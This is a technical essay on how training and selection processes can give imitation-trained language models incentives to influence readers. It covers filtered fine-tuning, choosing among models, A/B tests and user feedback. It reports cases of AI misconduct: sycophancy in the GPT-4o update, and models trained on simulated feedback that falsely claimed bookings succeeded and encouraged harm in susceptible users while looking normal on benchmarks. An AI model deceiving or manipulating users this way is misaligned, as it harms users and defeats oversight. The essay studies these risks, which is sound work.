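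Retraining therefore makes the translator drift, but not toward any target. Each run fits the translator to the texts it receives, which changes the next list as a side effect. The drift can still make the translator more persuasive, as it did in the example, but the calculation doesn't favor a text for being persuasive.

Steering would be aimed at predictability, not persuasion. The kind of text it would favour depends on how the writers respond, as the following table shows for three invented responses. All losses are squared errors.

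| Promotional share of the next list | Stable share | Loss at the stable share | Optimal share | Loss at the optimal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 + 0.5t | 40% | 0.24 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.30 + 0.5t | 60% | 0.24 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 0.10 + 0.8t | 50% | 0.25 | 0% or 100% | 0.10 |

In the first row, a steering translator would stop promoting. In the second, where the writers promote slightly more to begin with, it would promote every time. 70% of readers would then adopt the compound, even though the translator would gain nothing from the adoptions themselves.

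In the third row, retraining converges to the share with the highest performative risk. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that this can happen even when the loss is strongly convex and the stable point is unique. They also prove that the gap between the stable point and the optimum can be arbitrarily large. They compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas seem right because the people nearby repeat them.

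They also find a second threshold, at half the one for convergence. If ε is at most γ/(2β), and the data respond regularly enough, performative risk is convex, so a stable point cannot be its unique maximum. Between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining still converges, but it may converge to the point where that risk is highest. The first two rows of the table are at the lower threshold, which is why the risk in the worked example is a straight line. The third row is between the two thresholds.

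A stable point where performative risk is highest supports the no-incentive argument, because retraining would not settle there if it were a hidden way of minimising that risk. Such a point is less welcome for the translator's users, since nothing in the process stops it from settling on a style that serves nobody.

How far anyone could steer readers also depends on how widely the translator is used. *Performative Power* (2022) connects a firm's ability to steer the people whose data it predicts with its power over them. A translator that every chemistry laboratory uses could change how chemists write, while one among dozens would have much less effect on the next list of translation pairs.

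### Measuring the feedback

The figure of 0.5 in the example is invented, and theorems about retraining cannot supply a real one. When Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues wrote *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), they knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected drift caused by a model's own predictions. They therefore tested their detection method on synthetic data and on existing datasets to which they had added such drift. Models can plausibly change the writing they learn from, but how much a given translator does so has to be measured.

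Hardt shows that in the simplest case, a developer can calculate the stable share from three successive models, without retraining any further. The translators in the example promoted 30%, 35% and 37.5% of the time. The second increase is half the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5. Subtracting half of 0.30 from 0.35 leaves 0.20, the part of the response that does not depend on the translator. Together, these two values give a stable share of 40%.

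This method would be unreliable in practice. With 1,000 texts on each list, chance moves a measured share by about 1.5 percentage points, so a change of 2.5 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. The method also assumes that nothing else is changing. If a new employer starts rewarding demonstrators for enthusiasm, the shares will rise for a reason unrelated to the translator. Hardt notes that the ratio of successive changes then no longer measures only the feedback.

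Gower-Winter and colleagues use an experiment to distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with outside causes. Their method replaces the model's predictions for some cases with a fixed alternating pattern, switches the pattern at intervals, and checks whether later data follow it. Drift from other causes should not follow the switches. When the model caused no drift, the method still gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. Developers of a translation model could run a similar test by giving separate groups of demonstrators plainer or more promotional drafts, switching the groups after some months, and comparing what each group wrote. Participants would need to know about the study, and readers of the drafts would need protection from the promotional ones.

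### Predictions treated as interventions

Bengio and colleagues discuss an objection to their Predictor based on performativity, where publishing a forecast changes the event it predicts. In that case, it may seem that no forecast can be right, or that the Predictor will learn to choose forecasts that come true.

Bengio and colleagues reply that releasing a prediction is an action in the world, and that the Predictor should represent it as one. In causal modelling, to intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside rather than to observe it. They require the Predictor to answer questions of the form "how probable is this event if the system releases the forecast q?" This intervention may change the Predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past. No training signal may pass from the released forecast back to the Predictor, and the forecast's observed effects can enter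 only a later run's dataset.

Bengio and colleagues want to release a forecast that remains accurate after its release. Such a forecast is a fixed point, like the stable share of 40%. If a translator promoting with share q produces a list with promotional share 0.20 + 0.5q, only q = 0.40 produces a list with the same share. Some cases have several fixed points, as when a bank survives if the forecast is favorable and fails if it is unfavorable, and others have none. Bengio and colleagues assign the choice of forecast to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor, which has to use explicit criteria that people can audit. If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can choose the forecast that comes closest to being one.

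The arrangement is attractive because it separates predicting an effect from favouring it. A translator's developers could use a Predictor to learn that their next list will be 35% promotional, then decide what to do. The translator can't warn them, because it produces a text for each report without estimating the text's effects. If retraining has several stable points, the one it reaches depends on where it started, without anyone choosing it.

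### A chain of training runs

When a translator's effects on readers reach only a later dataset, no single training run gives its translator an instrumental control incentive over readers. In a causal diagram of two runs, a path leads from the first translator's text through its readers to the second list of translation pairs, and from there to the second translator's loss. No path leads back to the first translator's loss, because training computed that loss before anyone read the text. The second translator cannot affect the list it learns from. Bengio and colleagues make the corresponding point about the Predictor, that the current run does not reward attempts to manipulate later data.

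The chain as a whole contains a feedback loop through the reader, so premise 3, as written, is false of it. The loop matters only if something makes use of it, and plain retraining does not, because no step compares two translators by the data each would lead to.

A small change in procedure would introduce such a comparison. Suppose the developers give ten translators to ten separate groups of laboratories, wait a year, and keep the one with the lowest loss on what its own group then writes. Although the test uses fresh data, it measures performative risk, so it favours a translator that made its group's writing uniform. To follow the rule that Bengio and colleagues set for choosing between versions of the Predictor, the developers would have to test all ten on one set of pairs that none of the translators had influenced.

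Their reply also protects a translator less than it protects the Predictor. The Predictor would only have to explain a text by the old translator, but the next translator learns to write that text if it is included in the translation pairs. Bengio and colleagues' definition of consequence-invariant training excludes feedback in which a model's deployed outputs generate its own training gradients. Training a translator on its predecessor's drafts is close to this, except that the outputs affect the next training run.

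The Predictor's case also rests on Bengio and colleagues' assumption that nobody has selected the dataset to make the trained system cause a particular effect. They think such selection would be difficult and unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave deliberate attacks of this kind outside their analysis. Accidental selection is easier to imagine over a chain of training runs. A team whose compound sold well has more reason to write about it, so readers' decisions can affect which texts exist to be collected, even if the developers take everything they find.

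A series of training runs can therefore satisfy a weaker version of the premise, in which readers may affect later data as long as no one chooses pairs or models by how readers reacted. The claim that training gives no incentive to influence readers still holds, but the translator's style can drift from that of the first demonstrators. To prevent this, the developers would need new texts from people who have not read the translator's output, written from the solver's reports without a draft to work from. Such people will be harder to find the more widely the translator is used.

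## Selecting pairs or models by how readers react

Developers can make even the weaker version of premise 3 false without changing the loss formula or how updates work. They can use readers' reactions to choose which pairs go on the list or which finished translator to release. They can also let readers reply to the translator, so that it receives their reactions as input after training.

### Filtered pairs

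Suppose the developers have 1,000 write-ups of solver reports, 300 promotional and 700 plain, and train only on those whose readers then adopted the compound. At the adoption rates used so far, that leaves 210 promotional and 280 plain write-ups. The new training set is 43% promotional, so a translator that imitates it faithfully writes promotional text 43% of the time. The training program computes the same cross-entropy loss as before and never receives an adoption rate.

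Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write supervised fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples) in a form that makes the filter visible. Leaving out the source for brevity, training maximises

J = Σ μ(y) R(y) log p(y)

Here μ(y) is the probability that the data collection produces the text y, R(y) is the reward for that text, and p(y) is the probability the model gives it. Ordinary imitation is the special case in which every reward is 1 and μ is fixed and does not depend on the model. Filtering by adoption sets the reward to 1 if the reader adopted the compound and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 0.7 for promotional texts and 0.4 for plain ones. Promotional texts then have a weight of 0.21 and plain ones a weight of 0.28, and the best model divides its probability in that proportion.

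This makes filtered imitation a form of reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective when rewards are sparse. One can derive such a bound from the fact that u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u. Setting u = p(y)/μ(y) gives

Σ p(y) R(y) ≥ Σ μ(y) R(y) [1 + log(p(y)/μ(y))]

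The left side is the adoption rate the model would achieve. J is the only part of the right side that depends on the model, so training on the filtered list raises a lower bound on the adoption rate. For a translator that promotes 30% of the time, the bound and the actual rate are both 49%. The bound peaks at 50.8% when the translator promotes 43% of the time, where the actual rate is 52.9%. One round of filtering therefore stops at a promotion rate of 43%, whereas training directly on adoption would continue to 100%.

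*Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) had already connected reinforcement learning with supervised learning. Qin and Springenberg now call imitation of curated or filtered data the predominant way to fine-tune large language models, so a developer who says that a translator had "only supervised training" has not ruled out a reward. Many filters have nothing to do with persuasion. Developers who keep only correct solutions to mathematics problems are rewarding correctness, and a translator's developers could keep only write-ups that a checker finds faithful to the solver's report. The checker is also a reader, so having it compare each claim with the report would be safer than asking for its overall impression.

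A causal diagram of the training run doesn't show the filter. The readers reacted to the demonstrators' texts before training began, so the diagram still admits no incentive to control them, even though somebody selected the translator's examples for their effect on readers. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. An auditor would need the 510 rejected pairs to detect the selection, because the 490 surviving pairs alone would look like an ordinary list.

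### Filtering the translator's own output

The developers then have the new translator write the next batch, again keep the texts whose readers adopted the compound, and train on those. Each round multiplies the odds of a promotional text by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. The promotional share rises from 43% to 57% and then to 70%, and the adoption rate reaches 61%. With enough rounds, the translator would write promotional text every time.

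*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a general version of this process. Users see several outputs and pick one, and are more likely to pick those they value more. The next model learns only from the picks. The paper proves that, as this repeats, the expected reward rises to the highest level available at the start and the reward stops varying between outputs.

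They also find an exact link to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, so a smaller β permits more change. When users choose from a very large number of outputs, t rounds of picking and retraining produce the same model as this method with β = 1/t. The translator fits this formula if the reward is the logarithm of the adoption rate. Its three rounds of filtering are then equivalent to reinforcement learning with β = 1/3, although it was trained by imitation in every round.

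Selection can happen without the developers intending it. Ferbach and colleagues describe how the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and how the dataset JourneyDB collects the ones users chose to enlarge. Chemists might likewise publish the translations they liked and delete the rest, so a developer who gathered every translation on the web would get a set already filtered by the chemists' preferences.

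Texts from independent writers help less here than they did in plain retraining. Suppose half of each list is unfiltered text from writers who promote 30% of the time. Retraining would bring the translator to 30% if the other half were its own unfiltered output, but to about 44% if the other half were only output that led to adoption. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that, with this kind of filtering, real data keep the model within a bounded distance of the original distribution but no longer bring it back there.

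Readers' tastes may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes users whose preferences drift toward whatever the current model produces. If the model trains only on the outputs that users pick, an output with a sufficient head start eventually displaces all others, which the paper calls "winner lock-in". Adding a large enough share of fixed reference data makes the outcome the same whatever the starting point. In the translator's case, lock-in could let promotional writing displace other styles because readers had become used to it, even if they had no strong preference for it at first.

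This theory describes idealised models and users, but experiments in image generation give it some support. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that repeated retraining on curated output produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest preference score. It also found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from people who curated its output maliciously. A firm with a stake in one compound would have a motive to curate output this way.

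### Choosing among finished translators

Suppose instead that the list is unfiltered and the developers train ten translators on it. Because each run starts from different random parameters, their promotional shares range from 25% to 35%. Their average imitation loss varies little, from about 0.611 in the middle of this range to 0.617 at both ends. Adoption rises from 47.5% for the translator with the lowest promotional share to 50.5% for the one with the highest. If the developers release the translator with the highest adoption rate, readers' reactions have raised the promotional share to 35%.

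A single choice like this is weak because, with 200 readers per translator, chance typically moves the gap between two adoption rates by about 5 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the best and worst candidates. Selection becomes more powerful with many readers, candidates and rounds.

Krueger and colleagues built a small prediction task to see whether selection among models can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides. At each step, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the loss at any single step. But if the prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the current step's loss and removes 1 from the next step's.

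Ordinary gradient descent does not learn this trick, because it adjusts the predictions to reduce the present loss, and the previous prediction has already determined how much the numbers vary. Krueger and colleagues compared it with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 can score well later and be copied.

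With gradient descent alone, the learners almost never exploited the effect. With population-based training and the same loss, they often did, especially when populations were large and replacements were frequent.

A second task was a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. The learner is supposed to maximise only the present reward, so it should never cooperate. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner which cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so it is already receiving the benefit when the learners are compared. The same could happen in a short trial of translators, because a laboratory that has used one of them for a year may already write and think in ways that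 suit it.

Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, also learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even without selection among models. This happened only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and an artificial first memory, so the result is weaker evidence that the problem is common.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users came back more often when they liked what they saw. The researchers ran 20 recommenders at a time and, in one condition, copied the most accurate every ten steps. Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the user base and the users' interests faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and less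 change among the others. The researchers built the users' changeability into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify such change but gives little evidence about how changeable real readers are.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes a future step easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In both small tasks, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its level under ordinary training, although with ten learners compared after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. It did not noticeably reduce the changes in the news simulation. The researchers think the method is unsuitable there because the copies diverge and need different recommendations.

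A translator's developers could rotate their ten candidates among laboratories so that none would benefit from readers who had grown used to its style. But if they ranked the candidates by adoption, the most promotional one would still rank first in every laboratory, because promotional text affects whoever is reading it.

The same reasoning applies to choices that involve no training. Neighbouring checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, can differ in promotional share by a few percentage points. A prompt, which is an instruction that developers place before the solver's report, can make a much larger difference. An instruction to write for busy investors might raise the promotional share from 30% to 90% without changing any parameters. Developers who try fifty prompts and keep the one with the highest satisfaction are optimising for readers' reactions, and low loss on the translation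 pairs no longer limits how far the style can move. Customers who choose a vendor by satisfaction add another round of selection, even if each vendor followed the rules.

### User reactions as a test of new models

Companies commonly compare models with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and measures how they react. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that when users write their own prompts, their later requests depend on earlier replies. A model can therefore win by leading people to ask for things it does well, without answering any given request better. For example, a translator might get higher ratings if its readers began to submit only the reports that make good stories. Keeping the requests fixed would remove this effect but could hide real improvements that users need time to discover.

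*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of three versions of a chatbot. The developers trained two of them to attract "Love" reactions from users, one moderately and one aggressively. Giving more weight to predicted Love reactions brought more of them. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone, but the aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The developers found this problem by reading the replies. A company that looked only at the reaction count would have picked the aggressive version.

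OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when user reactions influence both training and the decision to release. The company finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

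Before the release, a small A/B test seemed to show that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on ideal responses and then applied reinforcement learning, with user ratings among the rewards, so the case isn't evidence that a translator trained only on fixed pairs would become sycophantic. The release decision is more relevant, because developers could make the same decision about a pure imitator, and a flattering translator would do better in an A/B test regardless of what caused the flattery.

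In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. For a translator, measuring long-term satisfaction would help if chemists came to regret a bad compound and lowered their ratings. But it would also credit the translator for lasting changes in what chemists want to read, which a same-day rating could not capture. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, which addresses this more directly because it lets other evidence overrule user approval.

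### Replies within a conversation

So far, readers' reactions have affected which model people use, but they can also affect the text that an unchanging model produces. A stateless translator, however, receives one solver report, produces one text and keeps nothing for the next request. If a chemist finds the text unconvincing, the translator never receives that reaction.

A conversational translator receives the chemist's objection as part of its next input. Its parameters remain frozen, but its next text depends on the reader's reaction to the last one, and over several turns it can settle on whatever explanation the reader accepts. This feedback is often useful, since a chemist who doesn't understand a term should be able to ask about it. It also gives the translator information about the reader that no solver report contains. Memory can carry this feedback into later conversations. OpenAI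 said that users' saved memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

The imitation loss does not reward a conversational translator for winning the argument. Whether the translator tries to win depends on how people behaved in the conversations it learned from. However, a few lines of code outside the model can still select for persuasive drafts. Suppose the interface has a button that requests another draft, and readers press it until a draft persuades them to adopt the compound. If each draft has the usual chance of success, 43% of the drafts they stop on will be promotional, the same share that filtering the training list produced. This filter works separately for each reader and does not require the developers to store or learn anything.

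### Training on feedback from susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when this kind of feedback does drive training, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained it to make highly rated conversations more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

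In a flight-booking task, the booking tool failed and the simulated user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy task, users wanted to do something harmful and rated the model well for supporting them. The model learned to encourage violence, theft and substance abuse.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users respond this way. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged harmful behaviour mainly with them and gave the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from those of the original model.

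Williams and colleagues first tried plain supervised fine-tuning on the best-rated conversations, repeated over several rounds. This is filtered imitation, the same kind of training a translator gets when its developers keep only the pairs that readers liked. The main experiments used a method that also learns from bad examples. Supervised fine-tuning gave similar results, although learning was slower and less reliable.

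Filtering pairs by reader reaction can lead a translator to promote more to susceptible readers. In a variation on the running example, each source includes a description of the reader, and 2% of readers are susceptible. They adopt the compound 90% of the time after a promotional text and 10% after a plain one, while everyone else adopts it 40% of the time either way. If the developers keep only the pairs that led to adoption, the promotional share stays at 30% for most readers but rises to 79% for the susceptible ones. The overall share rises only from 30% to 31%, so an auditor who checked only the average would probably miss the increase among susceptible readers. If the source contained nothing about the reader, the translator could not tell the two groups apart and would promote about 31% of the time to everyone.

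Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely reporting success and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Mixing in general safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their results are good evidence that training can find and exploit susceptible users if they give exploitable ratings, but they do not measure how many real readers would give such ratings. Paid annotators are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

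### When premise 3 holds

In its weaker form, premise 3 requires the following:

- **Pairs enter the list regardless of how readers reacted to them.** This includes choices made before the developers received the texts, such as a company's decision to archive only its successful write-ups. The developers should keep a record of excluded pairs and the reasons for excluding them.
- **Readers' reactions do not rank the candidates.** The developers can compare checkpoints, prompts and other settings by their loss on recorded pairs that no candidate influenced, or by checking texts against the solver's report.
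- **Selection over time follows the same rule.** A developer who never ranks models by satisfaction can still lose customers to one who does, so the market as a whole can fail this condition even if a particular training run meets it.

The premise covers the training pairs and the choice of model, but not the inputs the model receives after release. A conversational translator can therefore satisfy the premise and still adapt to each reader. To prevent this, the developers would have to keep replies, reader profiles and memory out of the input, and stop readers from requesting draft after draft until one persuades them.

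Applied strictly, the second condition would forbid developers from withdrawing a translator because it has misled chemists, since that choice is based on the translator's effect on readers. Responsible developers should withdraw it anyway. Withdrawing a translator for a documented error, such as leaving out an uncertainty that the solver reported, gives much less room for selection than ranking translators by adoption. It can still favour translators whose errors escape notice, and the risk grows each time the developers replace a rejected translator and test again.

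## What an imitator copies from its demonstrators

Even if premise 3 holds, the argument depends on premise 4, that a model does not persuade if its training gave it no incentive to. The translator that promotes the compound 30% of the time contradicts this premise as written, so it is more useful to ask how much an imitator can influence readers compared with the people it imitates.

### Where the loss is lowest

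Take a single solver report x, and let q(y|x) be the probability that a demonstrator writes the text y for it. With unlimited pairs, a model p has this average loss on the report:

−Σ q(y|x) log p(y|x) = −Σ q(y|x) log q(y|x) + Σ q(y|x) log [q(y|x) / p(y|x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the demonstrators' writing, which measures how unpredictable the writing is. The model cannot change this term. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every text the same probability that the demonstrators gave it. In the example, the entropy is 0.61, which is the faithful imitator's loss. For a copy that promotes 35% of the time, the divergence adds about 0.006.

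This target includes how and when the demonstrators swayed readers, such as which finding they put first and where they placed the doubt. Suppose there are equal numbers of patented and unpatented compounds, and the demonstrators promoted half of the patented ones and a tenth of the others. The overall share is still 30%, but a model that promotes every compound 30% of the time has a loss of 0.61, while one that matches the rate for each group has a loss of 0.51. Training therefore teaches the model to promote compounds more often when somebody stood to profit from them, even though the loss has no term for profit.

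### Goals, copied habits and inferred goals

A salesman mentions the doubt briefly because he wants readers to adopt the compound. A translator that reproduces his texts can copy this habit without having the goal that produced it.

Predicting text well can also require inferring what its writer wanted. Suppose sales staff wrote a quarter of the texts and 90% of their paragraphs are promotional, while scientists wrote the rest and 10% of theirs are. The overall share is again 30%. If the first paragraph of a text is promotional, the probability that sales staff wrote it is 0.225/0.30, or 75%. The probability that the next paragraph is promotional is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the first paragraph is not promotional, that probability is only about 13%. A model with the lowest loss must reproduce both probabilities, so its calculations have to track, in some form, who is probably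 writing and for what purpose.

Inferring a goal is different from pursuing it. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes between methods that learn how an expert acts and inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer why the expert acts that way. Once inverse reinforcement learning has estimated the expert's reward, ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it and may outperform the expert. If developers inferred that the demonstrators wanted adoptions and then trained a translator on that reward, they would again be training on adoption. Supervised imitation uses the same inference only to predict the next words.

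Cohen and Hutter defend a similar distinction inside the network, for a predictor with a goal-directed part that decides what to compute next. That part's goal would be an accurate prediction, and it would only need to model how its choices affect the computation, not the outside world. Their argument is about what such a part would plausibly learn, and low loss on translation pairs cannot confirm that a particular network learned it.

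### How much influence a copy can add

The total-variation distance e between a copy and its demonstrators is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. If 30% of the demonstrators' texts promote something and 35% of the copy's do, e is at least 0.05.

Let r(y) be the probability that someone who reads the text y reacts in a particular way, for example by adopting the compound. Leaving out the source, the copy changes the overall rate of that reaction by

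Σ [p(y) − q(y)] r(y)

The sum is largest, and equals e, when r is 1 for every text that the copy produces more often than the demonstrators do and 0 for every other text. Applying the same reasoning to readers who do not react gives the lower limit, so the two rates differ by at most e.

In the example, the bound is 5 percentage points, but the actual difference is only 1.5. The compound is adopted by 50.5% of the copy's readers and 49% of the demonstrators'. The difference is smaller than the bound because a promotional text raises the chance of adoption by only 30 points. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a nearly identical bound for any score between 0 and 1. It uses a related measure, the Hellinger distance, which is about 0.053 here.

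The bound covers readers' reactions that nobody thought to measure, and it holds however suggestible the readers are. It supports a weaker version of premise 4, in which a good imitator persuades about as much as its demonstrators did on the kinds of report in its training list.

Even this version assumes that readers react to a text in the same way whoever produced it. They may discount praise from a salesman but trust it in what they take to be a neutral translation. If that trust raised adoption after a promotional text from 70% to 80%, a perfect copy would lead 52% of readers to adopt the compound instead of 49%, even though e is zero. The bound also limits only the adoption rate, not the number of people who adopt. A copy with a million readers and the demonstrators' adoption rate would lead 490,000 people to adopt the compound, far more than a few writers could reach.

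The bound also allows large relative errors on rare events. If demonstrators would threaten a reader once in a million texts, a copy with an e of 0.01 could do so about once in a hundred and still satisfy the bound.

Developers will also struggle to measure e. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, caps e at the square root of half the divergence. For the copy at 35%, the cap is 0.053, close to the true value. But if a text has 500 word fragments and the copy's divergence averages 0.01 on each, the total divergence is 5 and the cap exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing. Developers also cannot calculate the divergence from the loss, because they do not know the entropy of the demonstrators' writing.

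A narrower comparison is more practical. Developers can set aside some reports and compare the share of promotional texts in the demonstrators' write-ups with the share in the model's. The model may word its write-ups differently from the demonstrators and still promote just as often. This comparison protects readers only against the habits that the developers thought to count.

### Errors that compound

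The model chooses each word based partly on the words it has already produced. In training, those earlier words always came from a demonstrator. If the model produces an odd word, the passage so far may be unlike any in its training data, which makes the next word more likely to be wrong too.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a learner errs at some rate when it continues the demonstrator's own sequences, its total error over T steps of its own can reach T² times that rate. Suppose a translator makes one slip per thousand words and, after a slip, gets every remaining word in the text wrong. In a text of 100 words, the chance of a slip is about 9.5%, and the average number of wrong words is about 5. If each slip affected only one word, the average would be 0.1. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate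 websites, repeats the warning.

Errors do not have to compound in this way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that minimising the logarithmic loss, which is the translator's loss, amounts to estimating the probabilities of whole sequences. With n demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's sequences and the demonstrator's is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

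2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of models the training could choose from, and the formula does not include the length of the text. For this result to limit a reader's reaction regardless of length, one of the available models must match the demonstrators exactly, and the number of models must not grow with the length. The second condition is plausible for networks that use the same parameters at every word, as transformers do. Adoption also suits the analysis because a reader makes one decision per text, whereas a score that added up separate rewards for every word could still grow with length.

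Demonstrators who vary in what they write are harder to copy than consistent ones. Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators vary, the imitator's error generally shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. For example, if the promotional share of a 1,000-text list has a chance error of about 1.5 points, cutting that error to 0.15 points takes 100,000 texts.

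In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not worsen with length. They also report that length made little difference in simplified language-generation tests, though those results were less clear.

Real demonstrators probably do not match any available model exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that next-word training can then produce a model much further from the demonstrator than the best available one, with a squared distance that grows in proportion to length. If the best model's squared distance is 0.0001, the trained model's could be around 0.05 on a text of 500 word fragments, ignoring constant factors. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) offers some experimental support from learners controlling simulated bodies with incomplete information. Copying became worse with length, especially for harder bodies such as a humanoid, and the paper suggests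 that a poor match between model and expert may matter more than a shortage of examples.

None of these results implies that a translator drifts toward persuasion. The loss does not favour persuasive mistakes over other mistakes. But after an early mistake, the text no longer closely resembles anything a demonstrator wrote, so the demonstrators' restraint is weaker evidence that the rest of the translation will be restrained.

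### Asking the demonstrator when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator designed to address both drift and rare events. It keeps a set of models that plausibly describe the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

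Suppose three plausible models of the translator's demonstrators predict a promotional text 20%, 25% and 30% of the time, and a plain one otherwise. The imitator gives each kind of text the lowest probability that any model gives it, so it writes a promotional text 20% of the time and a plain one 70% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 10%. If any of the plausible models rules out threatening the reader, the imitator never writes a threat itself.

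Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's requests for help become rarer over time, and that an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator. But the guaranteed upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator falls much more slowly than its probability under the demonstrator. They also ran a toy simulation of a travel agent with three demanding clients, who leave if the restaurant recommendations no longer fit their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client left.

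Their proof requires the set of possible models to contain the true demonstrator. Developers must also decide how implausible a model has to be before the imitator ignores it, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on this. For a translator, new answers from demonstrators would also add pairs to a list that was otherwise fixed, so the demonstrators would have to answer without knowing how readers had reacted. Even then, the method would keep the 30% promotional habit, because it only suppresses what demonstrators rarely do.

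### Choosing the likeliest text

A model can learn its demonstrators' probabilities and still produce outputs at different rates, because developers often lower the temperature, a setting that determines how strongly the model favours likely outputs. At temperature 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. At temperature 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 1. Near zero, it almost always chooses the most likely output.

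The table has only two options, a plain text and a promotional one. Besides the usual demonstrators, it includes a group that chooses the promotional text 60% of the time.

| Temperature | Copy's promotional share if demonstrators promote 30% | Adoption | Copy's promotional share if demonstrators promote 60% | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 49% | 60% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 45% | 69% | 61% |
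| Near 0 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 70% |

Sampling at a low temperature makes the model follow a majority habit consistently and drop a minority habit. The model that imitates the second group ends up as persuasive as a translator trained on adoption, though its own training never rewarded adoptions. Developers would not see the change in the loss on further recorded pairs, because they compute that loss from the probabilities the model learned, before they set the temperature.

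With real texts, the most likely text need not be in the most common style. If the 60% of texts that are promotional were spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and the 40% that are plain over only ten, each promotional wording would have a probability of 0.06% and each plain one 4%, so the most likely text would be plain. Developers usually apply the temperature word by word, which makes the outcome harder to predict, so they need to count promotional texts at the temperature that readers will get.

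### Pooling many writers

A model that imitates many people may outperform each of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on records of human chess games without giving them the players' ratings. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when sampled at a very low temperature.

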